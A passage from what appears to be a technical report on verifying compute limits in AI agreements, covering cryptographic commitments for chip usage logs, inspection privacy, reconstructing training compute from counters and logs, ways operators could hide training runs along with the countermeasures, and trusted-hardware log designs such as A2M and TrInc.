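Rial and Danezis's protocol also supports more complicated prices, such as a higher rate above a certain level of consumption. These require zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Simple time-of-day prices don't need these proofs, so the fast version of the protocol works much like the one by Jawurek and colleagues. The supplier can ask the customer to open particular readings, and the customer can agree or refuse.

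A customer might try to leave out expensive readings, so the meter numbers each one and the supplier checks that the numbers have no gaps. Rial and Danezis point out that the customer could still drop readings from the end if the supplier doesn't know how many to expect. They suggest that the meter sign the number of readings at the end of each billing period. The signed record number in the chip's log prevents truncation in the same way.

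### A sum over three minutes

Both schemes need commitments that can be added together without opening them. An ordinary hash doesn't allow this, but a Pedersen commitment does:

C = g^x × h^r mod p

Here x is the hidden number, r is a random number that stops anyone from guessing x, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The values g, h and p are public. In practice p would have hundreds of digits, but the example uses p = 383, g = 4 and h = 9.

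At 40% of its peak speed, the example chip performs 2.4 × 10^16 operations in a minute, or 24 in units of 10^15. Suppose the chip works normally for one minute, is idle for the next and works at half that pace for the third.

| Minute | Operations (x) | Random number (r) | Commitment (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 5 | 205 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 202 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 216 |

For the first minute, dividing 4^24 by 383 leaves a remainder of 226, and dividing 9^5 by 383 leaves 67. The product of these remainders is 15,142, which leaves 205 when divided by 383, so the commitment is 205. The chip signs the three commitments for the inspector and gives the operator the hidden numbers and the random numbers. The inspector can't tell from 202, the commitment for the idle minute, that the chip was idle.

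The inspector asks for the total. The operator adds up each column and answers with 36 operations and a combined random number of 16. The inspector then makes two calculations:

1. Multiplying the signed commitments, 205 × 202 × 216, leaves 361.
2. Calculating 4^36 × 9^16 from the operator's answer also leaves 361.

The results agree because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. If the operator had claimed 30 operations with the same random number, the second result would have been 357.

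In this toy version, the operator could try all 191 possible random numbers until one made the false total fit. With realistically large numbers, nobody knows how to do this unless the operator knows which power of g equals h. In Rial and Danezis's scheme, the supplier sets up g and h, so the customer never learns that power. For AI chips, the inspector could set them up.

The inspector can also ask to see one minute. For minute 2, the operator reveals 0 and 8, and the inspector confirms that 4^0 × 9^8 leaves a remainder of 202. The inspector then knows that the chip was idle in minute 2 and that the other two minutes add up to 36, but not how the work was divided between them. If the operator also opened minute 3, the inspector could work out minute 1 by subtraction.

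### Using commitments on AI chips

An AI chip could replace the plain number of operations in each one-minute record with a cryptographic commitment to it, and sign the chain head as before. The operator would keep the numbers. To check a cap on the whole site, the inspector would multiply all the commitments for the quarter and check the operator's total against the product. The operator could reveal even less by giving a zero-knowledge proof that the total is below the cap.

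The inspector can weight operations by format, just as the electricity schemes weight usage by price. If the chip makes separate commitments for 16-bit and 8-bit operations, the inspector can count each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit operation and check the weighted total without learning how much of each format the developer used.

The computation and storage required are manageable. The fast protocol by Rial and Danezis checked 28,400 readings a second on one processor core of about 2010, so it would take about 13 hours to check the example site's 1.3 billion one-minute records. Its commitments take 250 bytes per reading and would fill 324 GB, which is more than the log itself. Commitments based on elliptic curves, which are typically 33 bytes each today, would need 43 GB.

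The other fields in the record, such as the job label and the kernel hash, don't need to be added up, so ordinary hash commitments are enough for them. Each commitment needs its own random data, because the record of an idle minute is easy to guess. Rial and Danezis commit to the amount of electricity separately from the accompanying details, so the customer can reveal one without the other. A chip that did the same would let an inspector see which job was running without learning its size.

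Some information would still get out. An inspector who may ask for any sum can request the total for the quarter, then the total without one minute, and subtract to get the figure for that minute. The agreement should therefore list the permitted sums in advance. The inspector can also see the number of records. If a chip closes a record early whenever the job changes, the inspector can count the changes. The chip could avoid this by always writing the same number of records per minute and filling unused ones with zeros, which look like any other number once committed.

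Commitments also ease the conflict over how often to read a counter. The chip could sign a commitment to its running total every hour, and the operator could open only the last one of the quarter. The operator would also have to prove that the hourly totals never fell, without revealing them. The inspector would then have hourly evidence that the counter was not reset, but would learn only the final total.

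A more serious problem, which Rial and Danezis warn about, is that the meter's supplier could rig its random number generator and later work out every hidden reading. A country that buys its AI chips from a rival would have the same fear. In their alternative, the meter signs the plain readings, and the customer makes the commitments and proves that the meter signed the numbers inside them. This takes zero-knowledge proofs, which are far slower. The general version of their protocol, which also relies on such proofs, checked only about 11 readings a second. At that speed, one core would need more than three and a half years to check the site's records, though a few hundred modern cores could check them in days.

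### Evidence that stays with the operator

Commitments let an inspector start with almost no information and ask for more later. One proposed architecture for agreements between rival states applies this approach to a whole data centre, using equipment outside the AI chips. The proposal is only a working draft.

Devices called network taps copy the data that passes between a group of AI servers and the outside world. Each tap hashes the data, signs the hashes and sends only those to the inspector, while the operator stores the data. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must bring the corresponding data into a secure room inside its own facility. Computers there check that the data match the hashes, test the data against the agreed rules and release a result in a fixed format.

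Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. A split optical cable gives the operator a copy of everything the taps send, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else leaves the building. In the secure room, each side runs its own computers on the same data and compares the results. The inspector can also test old evidence with new software, so an operator who cheats would have to anticipate detection methods that don't exist yet.

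The evidence includes what users asked and what the model answered, so it is much richer than a chip's log and much more sensitive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that such data could include medical records or classified intelligence, and that storing them may conflict with data protection rules. Some AI companies also promise certain customers that they will retain nothing. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model.

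They suggest keeping the data for only a short time, perhaps days, or letting large customers store their own. The inspector could also choose a random sample from the hashes and let the operator delete the rest. But if the operator deleted everything after a week, an inspector who became suspicious on day 90 would find nothing from day 20. It would make sense to delete users' data early and keep the chips' own records, which are only 259 GB for the quarter, for several years.

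Opening a few records at random can expose a large fraud. To hide a run of 10^25 operations at 40% of peak speed, the operator of the example site would have to falsify about 32% of the one-minute records. An inspector who opened ten at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one false record. Detecting a much smaller fraud would require a bigger sample. Opening 3,000 records without finding a false one would give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% are false. Both figures assume that the inspector can recognise a false record after opening it, and that the operator can't predict which records the inspector will choose.

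### Trade secrets and military use

Operators worry about leaks as much as about the inspectors. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a government agency holding developers' records becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal them. Governments also run AI chips for military and intelligence work, and already regard computing hardware as a major target for espionage. A rise in the daily totals at a military site might reveal that something was about to happen, even if nobody knew what the chips were computing.

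O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s for telephones. It was built to let government agencies listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. Concerns about privacy and about weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide adoption. AI developers could easily see an on-chip log as another attempt at the same thing.

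Commitments answer the comparison with the Clipper chip fairly well. The chip let the government listen without the user's help, whereas the operator of a committed log has to take part in every opening and knows exactly what the inspector has learned. O'Gara and colleagues recommend this kind of permission-based sharing. They also recommend monitoring only the highest-risk hardware and publishing the mechanism's design so that developers can check it for hidden access.

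Baker and colleagues would keep the result of a compliance test as small as possible, ideally a yes or no. Even a few kilobytes might be enough to leak an algorithm, though copying a large model's weights would take terabytes.

Military sites are harder to accommodate because a government may refuse to let a rival's inspectors see even one total. But if the agreement exempted these sites, a state could do forbidden training there. A zero-knowledge proof that a site stayed below its cap would reveal the least, though it would still confirm that the site exists and has registered chips.

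### Records that are never opened or are lost

The inspector objects that a commitment proves only that some record existed. The operator can refuse to open the commitment or claim to have lost the record.

Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for handling refusals. Inspectors there can presume that a country that won't cooperate is hiding a violation. An AI agreement could also make refusal itself a violation. The operator would then gain little by refusing unless the hidden work was worth more than the penalty, as it might be for a state close to a military advantage.

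The inspector also needs options short of an accusation, because records can be missing or inconsistent for innocent reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then taking larger samples from the suspicious site, and then letting people examine material that normally only software would check. In an extreme case, the inspector could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. Each step makes the operator reveal more information or lose more money, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order.

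Counting every missing minute as if the chips had run at peak speed removes most of the benefit of destroying records. But it doesn't recover the evidence, and a fire could destroy an honest operator's records too. A better precaution is to give the inspector an encrypted copy. Rial and Danezis do something similar for electricity: the meter encrypts its readings and stores them on a remote server, and only the customer has the key. An encrypted copy of the example site's log would fit on one disk in the inspector's office.

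The operator could still lose the key, or claim to have lost it. To guard against this, the two sides could split the key among five independent parties, so that any three could recover it together but none could read the log alone. The operator would then have to trust that no three of them would collude, and a state with military secrets might not accept that.

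## Reconstructing past use from each kind of record

On day 90, the inspector of the example site has an opening and a closing reading from each of the 10,000 chips. The operator has declared four training runs: model A with 8 × 10^24 operations, B with 6 × 10^24, C with 4 × 10^24 and D with 2 × 10^24. Each run is below the EU threshold of 10^25, and together they total 2.0 × 10^25. We assume that the inventory is complete, every chip replies and the meters count correctly.

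### The inspection with counters alone

The inspector subtracts each chip's opening reading from its closing one. If a chip's counter went from 1.0368 × 10^21 to 4.1472 × 10^21, the chip performed 3.1104 × 10^21 operations, 40% of the 7.776 × 10^21 it could have performed at peak speed. Adding up all 10,000 chips gives 3.11 × 10^25 operations. If every chip restarted three times, up to 1.1 × 10^23 of these, about a third of 1%, could come from rounding.

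The total exceeds the declaration by 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or 36% of the site's work. That would be enough for an undeclared run above the threshold. The inspector also knows that no run confined to this site and these 90 days used more than 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

How much that helps depends on the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to do so. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26. At that level, the counters alone would show that every run confined to the site was below the threshold.

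Cumulative counters don't reveal whether any single run exceeded a threshold of 10^25 operations. A total of 3.1 × 10^25 operations could come from one run at about three times the threshold, or from forty runs of about 7.8 × 10^23 each.

### What intermediate readings add

Suppose the inspector also has daily readings, which show the same busy period as in the privacy example, from day 20 to day 60. The site performed 5.2 × 10^24 operations in the first 20 days, 1.8 × 10^25 in the next 40 and 7.8 × 10^24 in the last 30. Neither the first 20 days nor the last 30 had enough operations for a run above the threshold. Unless such a run paused for the 40 days in between, it must have been active during part of them, so the inspector knows which weeks to ask about.

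Readings from individual chips also limit how many chips a run could have used, because a chip whose counter stayed flat for a week was not used in any run that week.

Even readings taken every minute wouldn't show which chips worked together. If 4,000 counters start rising at 09:00 and stop at 17:00, the chips may have trained one model, run hundreds of small training jobs, or run separate copies of a chatbot for customers who work office hours. The data that chips exchange would help distinguish these cases, but the counters don't record it. Counters that all stop in the same minute suggest a shared job, though a power fault would also stop unrelated jobs.

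Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical restriction that would make this question easier to answer. The operator would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and outside links too slow for the data exchanged in large training runs. At peak speed, 128 chips can perform 1.0 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, a tenth of the threshold, so no group could cross it alone, whatever its chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could get around the slow links, and that the limits might be too strict for permitted uses that move a lot of data, such as video.

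### Work that the chips repeated

The operator may have an innocent explanation for the missing 1.1 × 10^25 operations. During training, a chip runs each batch of data forward through the model and then works backward to calculate how to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. These take up a lot of memory, so developers often have the chips discard some of them and calculate them again later. The counter includes both calculations, but the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token includes only the first.

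Scher and Thiergart illustrate the problem using a run declared at 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the same ratio applied at the example site, the declared runs would have taken 3.0 × 10^25 operations, and only 1.1 × 10^24 would be unexplained. An inspector with only counters can't tell whether the extra operations were repeated work or were used to train another model.

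A ratio of 1.5 is rather high if the only extra work is recomputing activations to save memory. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) puts the backward pass at twice the operations of the forward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass therefore turns three units of work into four, a ratio of 1.33. NVIDIA's developer guide *Activation Recomputation* gives a similar figure of 30% extra work per layer.

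The 2022 paper also describes a method that takes less computation because it repeats only part of attention, the step that relates the tokens in a text to each other. By the paper's formulas, this method adds about 2.6% to the computation if the model represents each token with twice as many numbers as there are tokens in a training sequence.

| Assumption about repeated work | Ratio | Operations explained | Operations unexplained |
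|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 × 10^25 | 1.11 × 10^25 |
| Part of the attention calculation | 1.03 | 2.05 × 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| Every layer, using NVIDIA's figure | 1.30 | 2.60 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| The whole forward pass | 1.33 | 2.67 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Scher and Thiergart's illustration | 1.50 | 3.00 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

The unexplained work falls below 10^25 once the ratio passes about 1.06, so a fairly small amount of repeated work is enough to rule out a hidden run above the threshold. An operator who claims a ratio of 1.5 should still have to explain why it is that high. Work redone after a crash might account for some of it.

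The explanation also applies only to training. Baker and colleagues note that chips answering users' questions don't normally repeat work this way. If half of the declared operations had gone into answering questions, a ratio of 1.5 would apply only to the other half, and 6.1 × 10^24 operations would remain unexplained.

### Choosing a ratio in advance

An agreement could fix the ratio the inspector will accept. The strictest ratio is 1, which makes no allowance for repeated work. But an honest operator who repeated every forward pass would then have to explain 6.7 × 10^24 operations. The agreement could forbid repeated work, but Baker and colleagues expect this to make training substantially less efficient.

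Accepting a high ratio leaves room for cheating. If the inspector accepts 1.5 and the operator needs only 1.03, the difference on 2.0 × 10^25 declared operations is about 9.5 × 10^24. The operator could use nearly all of that for a hidden run just under the threshold, and the accounts would still balance. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators to keep the ratio under a cap. A cap of 1.33 would allow developers to repeat the whole forward pass and would reduce the room for cheating to about 6 × 10^24 operations.

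Without counters, an inspector could compare chip-hours instead of operations, which is one method that Baker and colleagues describe. The site had 21.6 million chip-hours in the 90 days. To be safe, the inspector assumes that the declared runs were efficient, at 50% of peak speed, which Baker and colleagues say training already commonly reaches. At that speed, the declared work took 11.1 million chip-hours. In the remaining 10.5 million, the chips could have performed another 1.9 × 10^25 operations. With a counter, the inspector could lower this figure to 1.1 × 10^25, because the counter shows that the chips averaged only 40% of peak speed.

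### What the legal threshold counts

The EU threshold doesn't include this kind of repeated work. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, list "recomputation of activations to save memory" among the computation that developers need not count. The guidelines aren't binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission says the list may change as technology evolves.

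A counter's total can therefore be higher than the legal figure. If the chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations for a model and the ratio was 1.33, the legal figure is 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

Other exclusions widen the gap. Developers may leave out tests of the finished model, experiments that only taught the staff something, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers. They have to include the generation of synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even the data they discard. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The counter rises in the same way for both the excluded and the included work.

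The legal figure can also be higher than the site's counters show. If a developer starts from an existing model's weights, the computation used to produce those weights counts too. If they took 8 × 10^24 operations to produce, just over 2 × 10^24 more at the site would cross the threshold.

Under the EU guidelines, developers should count all operations equally, whatever their number format. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as much as a 16-bit one, and the chip's raw total needs no weights.

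They also allow an error of 30% in the developer's estimate. If the true figures were 30% higher than all four of the example's estimates, honest error would explain 6 × 10^24 of the missing operations. Model A, declared at 8 × 10^24, could then have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. An inspector who wants to enforce the limit closely has to find out how much work went into model A instead of relying on the estimate.

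### Attributing work to runs

With a log, the operator hands over 129,600 one-minute records for each chip. The inspector checks them against the signed chain heads and then adds up the operations under each job label.

| Job label | Operations in the log | Declared operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.20 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 9.0 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.5 |
| Model C | 6.0 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.5 |
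| Model D | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 1.5 |
| Tests and experiments | 1.1 × 10^24 | None | |

The log matches the operator's explanation, and the previously unexplained work is listed there as tests and experiments. A mistake would matter most for model A, because the chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations under its label. If the real ratio was above 1.2, model A stayed below the threshold. If it was lower, either model A crossed the threshold or some of those operations belonged to another job.

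Labels can also split up one model's training. If the run called model B started from model A's finished weights, the guidelines would count both runs toward model B, for a total of 1.4 × 10^25. The one-minute records show which jobs ran and how much data the chips exchanged, but not which weights a job started from. The specification could fix this by requiring the operator to include a hash of the starting weights in every job description.

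Monfared and colleagues point out that when operators divide one GPU among several customers at the same time, it is impossible to attribute the chip's work to individual customers from ordinary usage data. A chip that allows such sharing should write separate records for each share.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to attribute work without job labels. A secure processor beside each AI chip tracks how much computation went into each intermediate result, such as a piece of the model's weights. When the chip sends that result to another chip, the processor attaches a verifiable receipt for that amount. An inspector can follow the receipts from the finished weights back to the random numbers that training started from, and add up the operations along the way. The receipts can also contain hashes of the training data.

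The processors have to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose two chips each perform 10 operations and exchange their results, so both now hold a result that took 20. Each then performs another 10, bringing its count to 30, and they combine their results again. Adding the two counts gives 60, but the chips performed only 40 operations. The receipts therefore need to record where each operation came from, which takes more detail than a single number per result.

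### Re-running selected segments

The inspector can test the labels and the ratio by picking random segments of a run and having them repeated. The stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints is a convenient segment. The operator supplies the starting weights, data and code, and a data centre that both sides trust repeats the training and checks that it ends with the same weights. Scher and Thiergart think this asks for a lot of trust, since the code and weights may be among a country's most closely guarded secrets.

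If model A's developers saved a checkpoint every hour for 90 days, those checkpoints divide the run into 2,160 segments of about 5.6 × 10^21 operations each. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips working at 40% of peak speed could repeat one segment in just under four hours and 30 segments in five days. If a tenth of the segments were false, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one false segment.

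The trusted chips also have counters, so the inspector can measure the ratio. Model A's declared work comes to 3.7 × 10^21 operations per segment.

- If the trusted chips need 5.6 × 10^21 operations, the ratio is 1.5, as the operator claimed.
- If they need 4.9 × 10^21, the ratio is 1.33. The operator either trained model A for longer than declared or hid 1.3 × 10^24 other operations under its label. Model A would still be below the threshold in both cases.
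- If they need only 3.8 × 10^21, the ratio is 1.03. Either model A used about 1.17 × 10^25 operations and crossed the threshold, or 3.8 × 10^24 of the operations under its label belonged to something else.

The trusted cluster has to use the operator's original settings for this. A smaller cluster has less total memory and might have to repeat more work than the original chips did.

The weights won't match exactly, because different devices don't always round results the same way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measured these errors for several models and found them small enough for verification, though they grew with the length of the calculation that the checker repeated. Shorter segments give a closer match, but the developer has to stop and hash the weights more often, which slows training. If the inspector tolerates a larger mismatch to save that time, an operator can change more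 without being detected.

### Snapshots of model weights

A hidden run won't appear among the operator's checkpoints, so re-running declared segments can't find it directly. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips log snapshots of the model weights they are working on. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data, settings, checkpoints and random numbers needed to repeat it. The inspector can pick a logged snapshot and ask which declared run it came from. If the operator names a run, the trusted data centre re-runs the training around that point. If no declared run produces those weights, the chip did work that the operator didn't declare.

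Random snapshots work well for finding fairly small hidden runs. A hidden run of 10^24 operations would be about 3% of the site's work. If the chips worked at a constant pace and took 100 snapshots at random moments, there would be a 96% chance that at least one snapshot came from the hidden run.

Later work has mostly dealt with operators who falsify the transcript. Baker and colleagues describe a follow-up study by Choi and colleagues, also from 2023, which sets two requirements. Re-running the transcript must produce the claimed weights, and the operator must have had no practical way to produce a convincing transcript without doing the training.

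The second requirement is much harder to meet. An operator could join records from two different training runs and present them as one. Every segment would pass a re-run except the one containing the join, and an inspector who re-ran 30 of the 2,160 segments at random would have only a 1.4% chance of including it. Choi and colleagues therefore use tests that need little compute, so the inspector can apply them to every segment. For instance, the weights shouldn't change abruptly between checkpoints, and each checkpoint should show signs of having memorised the most recent training data.

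An operator might also choose the training data or the starting weights so that a false transcript passes the inspector's checks. The inspector can make this much harder by requiring the starting weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random. But the order can't be random when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some forms of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Baker and colleagues caution that these defences have had only limited testing and that new attacks may emerge.

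Petrie and Aarne's random memory snapshots are closer to what Shavit had in mind than an ordinary checkpoint log is. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that data centres could start keeping registries of training transcripts in less than a year, but that re-running parts of the transcripts for verification was one to five years away.

### Recognising training from its pattern

Workload classification could help an inspector who isn't allowed to see code or weights. The classifiers that achieved the 95% accuracy mentioned earlier were trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset. According to Ansari, they recognised AI training across ten model architectures. They used measurements of the whole cluster, such as power consumption and network traffic, and of individual machines, such as how busy the processors and their memory were.

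The customers in this setting were not trying to hide anything, which matters more than the 5% error rate. A run of 10^25 operations at the example site would take about 289,000 chip-days. A classifier that missed 5% of those at random would still flag about 275,000, enough to make the run obvious. An operator who deliberately disguised the run might get most of it past the classifier, and this kind of evasion is largely untested. Ansari adds that accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training over several cloud providers.

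Scher and Thiergart think an operator could disguise its jobs with fairly little loss of efficiency. It might, for example, accept 20% slower training to make the training look like a chatbot answering questions. They suggest giving the inspector temporary access to the code while the site runs its usual permitted jobs. The inspector would record what those jobs look like from outside and later check only that the measurements still match. The inspector would need access again whenever the operator substantially changed its software.

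The 200-byte record includes operations and data traffic but not the power and memory use that these classifiers also measured, so the designer would need to add fields or the inspector would need separate sensors. A classifier that recognises training also doesn't show how many models the chips trained, because it could label both forty small runs and one large run as "training".

### Authentic records with false labels

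A log can pass every cryptographic check and still contain false labels. Suppose the operator trained a hidden model E on some of the chips assigned to model A and labelled those minutes "model A". The operation counts, the links and the chain heads would all be correct.

Re-running a segment of model A might not reveal the lie either, because the re-run measures the ratio for the code the operator submits, which may not be the code that ran on day 35. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could add calculations that don't affect the result. The trusted cluster would perform this useless work and measure a ratio of 1.5, although the original chips had a ratio of 1.03 and spent the rest of their time on model E.

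The running hash of kernels in each one-minute record makes this much harder. The operator has to supply a list of kernels that matches the hash, and the submitted code has to launch the same kernels. Adding useless calculations after the event would change the list. If the chips did repeat the forward pass, the inspector should see the same kernels again during the backward pass.

But a kernel doesn't identify the data it worked on. An operator could run the forward pass of a second model with the same design and claim that the chips were recalculating model A's activations. Forward passes alone can't train model E, but they could generate synthetic training data for it. A snapshot of the chip's memory might reveal this, because it would contain the second model's weights.

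The operator can also hide tricks in the training code. Baker and colleagues give the example of a program that supposedly trains a model but copies finished weights that the operator has hidden in the data. Re-running it produces exactly the declared result. They suggest requiring the operator to split the program into separate standard parts for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. The inspector can then limit what each part may read or change, and can replace the backward pass with a trusted version to see whether the results agree.

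An operator might find it simpler to label hidden training as answering users' questions. The inspector could then ask for the questions and answers from a random sample of minutes, within any privacy limits the agreement sets, and rerun the declared model on them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that, for a model with 100 billion active parameters, checking 3,200 texts averaging 6,000 tokens would take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. One of the example site's chips could do this in under three hours. Ordinary processors would probably need at least ten times as many operations, because they would have to imitate the order in which an AI chip adds numbers.

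Such a check works only if the sampled answers took a lot of computation to produce. An operator could declare a large model but choose questions whose answers a much smaller one could predict, and use the time saved for something else. Baker and colleagues propose checking the activations as well as the answers, since the small model's activations would be different. The operator could try to calculate the right activations after the inspector asks for them. To prevent this, the specification should require each minute's job description to include hashes of the questions, the answers and a sample of the activations. An operator who hid training during a minute on day 35 would then have to prepare false evidence for that minute the same day, without knowing whether the inspector would ever ask for it.

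## Binding a log to a counter and choosing a design

If a chip's log has a gap, an inspector can't tell from the log alone how much work the chip did during it. If the chip writes the counter's value into every record, the inspector can measure the work done during the gap and still read the records on either side of it.

### Counter values in every record

The 200-byte record has a 12-byte field for the number of operations in the interval and 12 spare bytes. In a bound log, the chip instead uses this space to store the counter's values at the start and end of the interval. The record stays the same length, and the inspector subtracts the start value from the end value to get the number of operations. The hash covers both values, so the operator can't change either without changing the chain head.

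The signed reading also combines the two designs, with the counter's value, the chain head and the latest record number under one signature. The whole reading takes 238 bytes. The chip closes its current record when the inspector's nonce arrives, even if the minute isn't over, so that the record and the reading end at the same value. Besides its signing key, the chip has to protect 52 bytes: 12 for the counter, 32 for the chain head and 8 for the record number.

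After checking the hashes, the inspector makes three comparisons:

1. The first record must start at the value in the opening signed reading.
2. Every later record must start at the value where the previous record ended.
3. The last record must end at the value in the closing signed reading.

If all three hold, the recorded operations add up to exactly the increase between the two readings. The table shows three hourly records from the example chip, in units of 10^16 operations. The opening reading was 5,000 and the closing reading was 5,360.

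| Record | Counter at start | Counter at end | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,144 | 144 |
| 2 | 5,144 | 5,288 | 144 |
| 3 | 5,288 | 5,360 | 72 |

If the operator deletes record 2, record 1 ends at 5,144 and the next surviving record starts at 5,288, so 144 units of work are missing. If the operator deletes record 3 instead, the log ends at 5,288 and the signed reading is 72 units higher.

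The hash chain is still necessary. An operator could delete record 2 and change record 3 to start at 5,144. The values would then be continuous, and record 3 would show 216 units in an hour, which is believable for a chip that can perform 360. The tampering would be detectable only because the chain head would be wrong.

After a power failure the chip rounds its total up, so its next record would start higher than the last one ended. To cover this gap, the chip should write a restart record that runs from the last saved total to the rounded one, and the inspector should treat the difference as work of unknown type. The chip also has to save the counter's total and the chain head in a single step, because a power cut between two separate saves could leave a total from one record and a head from another.

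Binding doesn't prevent rollback. If someone restores an old value of the counter alone, the break is visible because the next record starts below the end of the previous one. But if they restore all 52 bytes, the counter and the log go back together, and the inspector still needs frequent signed readings to notice.

### Nine missing days

Suppose the operator of the example site hands over the records for 81 of the 90 days. Each chip's 12,960 records for days 41 to 49 are missing, and the operator blames a storage fault.

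On one chip, the last record before the gap ends at 2.41920 × 10^21 and the first record after it starts at 2.73024 × 10^21, so the chip performed 3.1104 × 10^20 operations in between. The other chips worked at the same pace, so the site's log is missing 3.1 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the site's work for the quarter.

Without counter values, the inspector would have to assume that the chips ran at peak speed for all nine days. That would put the missing work at 7.8 × 10^24 operations, two and a half times the real figure. The counter therefore helps an honest operator whose disk broke. It also prevents a dishonest operator from gaining by running the chips faster on days whose logs it plans to lose, because the extra work would widen the gap between the counter values.

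The gap is too small to contain a whole run of 10^25 operations, but it could contain part of one. If a run used 8 × 10^24 operations on the other 81 days and all of the missing work also belonged to it, its total would be 1.11 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold before any allowance for repeated work.

The counter values can't show what the missing work was. The chips might have been used to continue a declared run, answer users' questions or train something else, and the kernel hashes that could have helped identify the work were lost with the records. The inspector can ask for checkpoints from before and after the gap and have a sample of the training between them rerun. If the operator can't supply the checkpoints, a strict agreement could count all the missing work toward whichever declared run is closest to the limit.

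### A trusted log or a trusted counter

Researchers on distributed systems, in which computers cooperate over a network, have studied how little trusted hardware such a record needs to prevent equivocation. Equivocation means giving different people conflicting accounts, such as two versions of one log.

Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, proposed putting the log itself inside a trusted part of the computer. The rest of the computer can add entries but can't replace them. Each entry gets the next sequence number and a running hash:

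d_n = h(n || x_n || d_(n−1))

Here x_n is the new entry and d_(n−1) is the running hash before it. The trusted part, A2M, keeps only the most recent entries. If someone asks for an older one, A2M returns a signed reply that the entry existed but is no longer stored, so the owner can't claim it never existed.

Chun and colleagues tested A2M on groups of servers that keep copies of the same data and must agree on the order of requests. With ordinary hardware, such a group can't work correctly if a third or more of its servers are faulty or dishonest. One A2M design works as long as fewer than half of the servers are faulty or dishonest. It slowed a shared file system by about 4% compared with the usual protocol.

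An honest owner whose computers might be hacked can set up the trusted part alone. If the owner might cheat, someone else has to set it up, such as the hardware manufacturer. AI chips fall into the second case, so both the operator and the inspector would have to trust the manufacturer or find a way to check its work.

A log inside the chip needs protected storage for its entries. Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, showed that a counter and a secret key are enough. Their device could be as simple as a smartcard plugged into a USB port, and the log can stay on an ordinary disk. To add a record, the computer sends the device a hash of the record and the new value it wants for the counter. The device then works in four steps:

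1. It checks that the new value isn't lower than the current one.
2. It signs a statement containing its own identity, the old value, the new value and the hash.
3. It keeps a copy of the statement in a short queue.
4. It raises the counter to the new value.

A statement that takes the counter from 5,000 to 5,144 uses up every value from 5,001 to 5,144. The counter never falls, so the device can't sign a second statement for any of those values, and the owner can't produce two versions of that part of the log. If a statement is missing, the log has a gap where its values should be. An inspector can find out the current value by sending a nonce, which the device signs in a statement whose old and new values are equal.

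Levin and colleagues also argue that a trusted device can hardly be simpler. A device that signs n different records needs at least log2(n) bits of memory. With less, it would eventually return to an earlier state and have no way to detect that it had already signed a record in that state. An AI chip writes about 2.6 million one-minute records in five years, which requires 22 bits.

They rebuilt A2M with this device and compared the two on the same type of smartcard. Adding an entry took 188 milliseconds instead of 552. Looking up an existing entry took about 0.01 milliseconds instead of 304, because the computer could read it from its own disk. Only deleting old entries was slower, at 188 milliseconds instead of 29.

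In TrInc, the computer proposes the new counter value, which is harmless if the counter only numbers messages. On an AI chip, the counter would represent work, so the chip's meter would have to supply the value instead. Otherwise, the operator could choose how much work to report.

The queue is worth copying because it lets the owner recover a statement if the power fails after the device has raised its counter but before the computer has saved the statement. Levin and colleagues suggest a queue of perhaps ten statements. An AI chip could keep its last ten records in 2,000 bytes of permanent memory, which would make an honest operator less likely to have unexplained gaps in its log.

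### Newer systems with the same check

*TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) moves the trusted counter and keys into a network card. For each connection, the card keeps one counter for messages sent and another for messages received. It attaches the counter value to every outgoing message, along with a keyed hash of the message, the counter value and the card's identity. The receiving card recalculates the hash and checks that the counter value is the next one it expects. The counter check fails if a message was lost, repeated or reordered.

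The card delivered messages with a third to a fifth of the delay of software that relied on protected areas of ordinary processors, and systems built on it, including a version of A2M, handled up to six times as many requests. Such cards could help an inspector compare the data that servers exchange during training, but they wouldn't detect data that chips exchange inside a single server, and they don't count operations.

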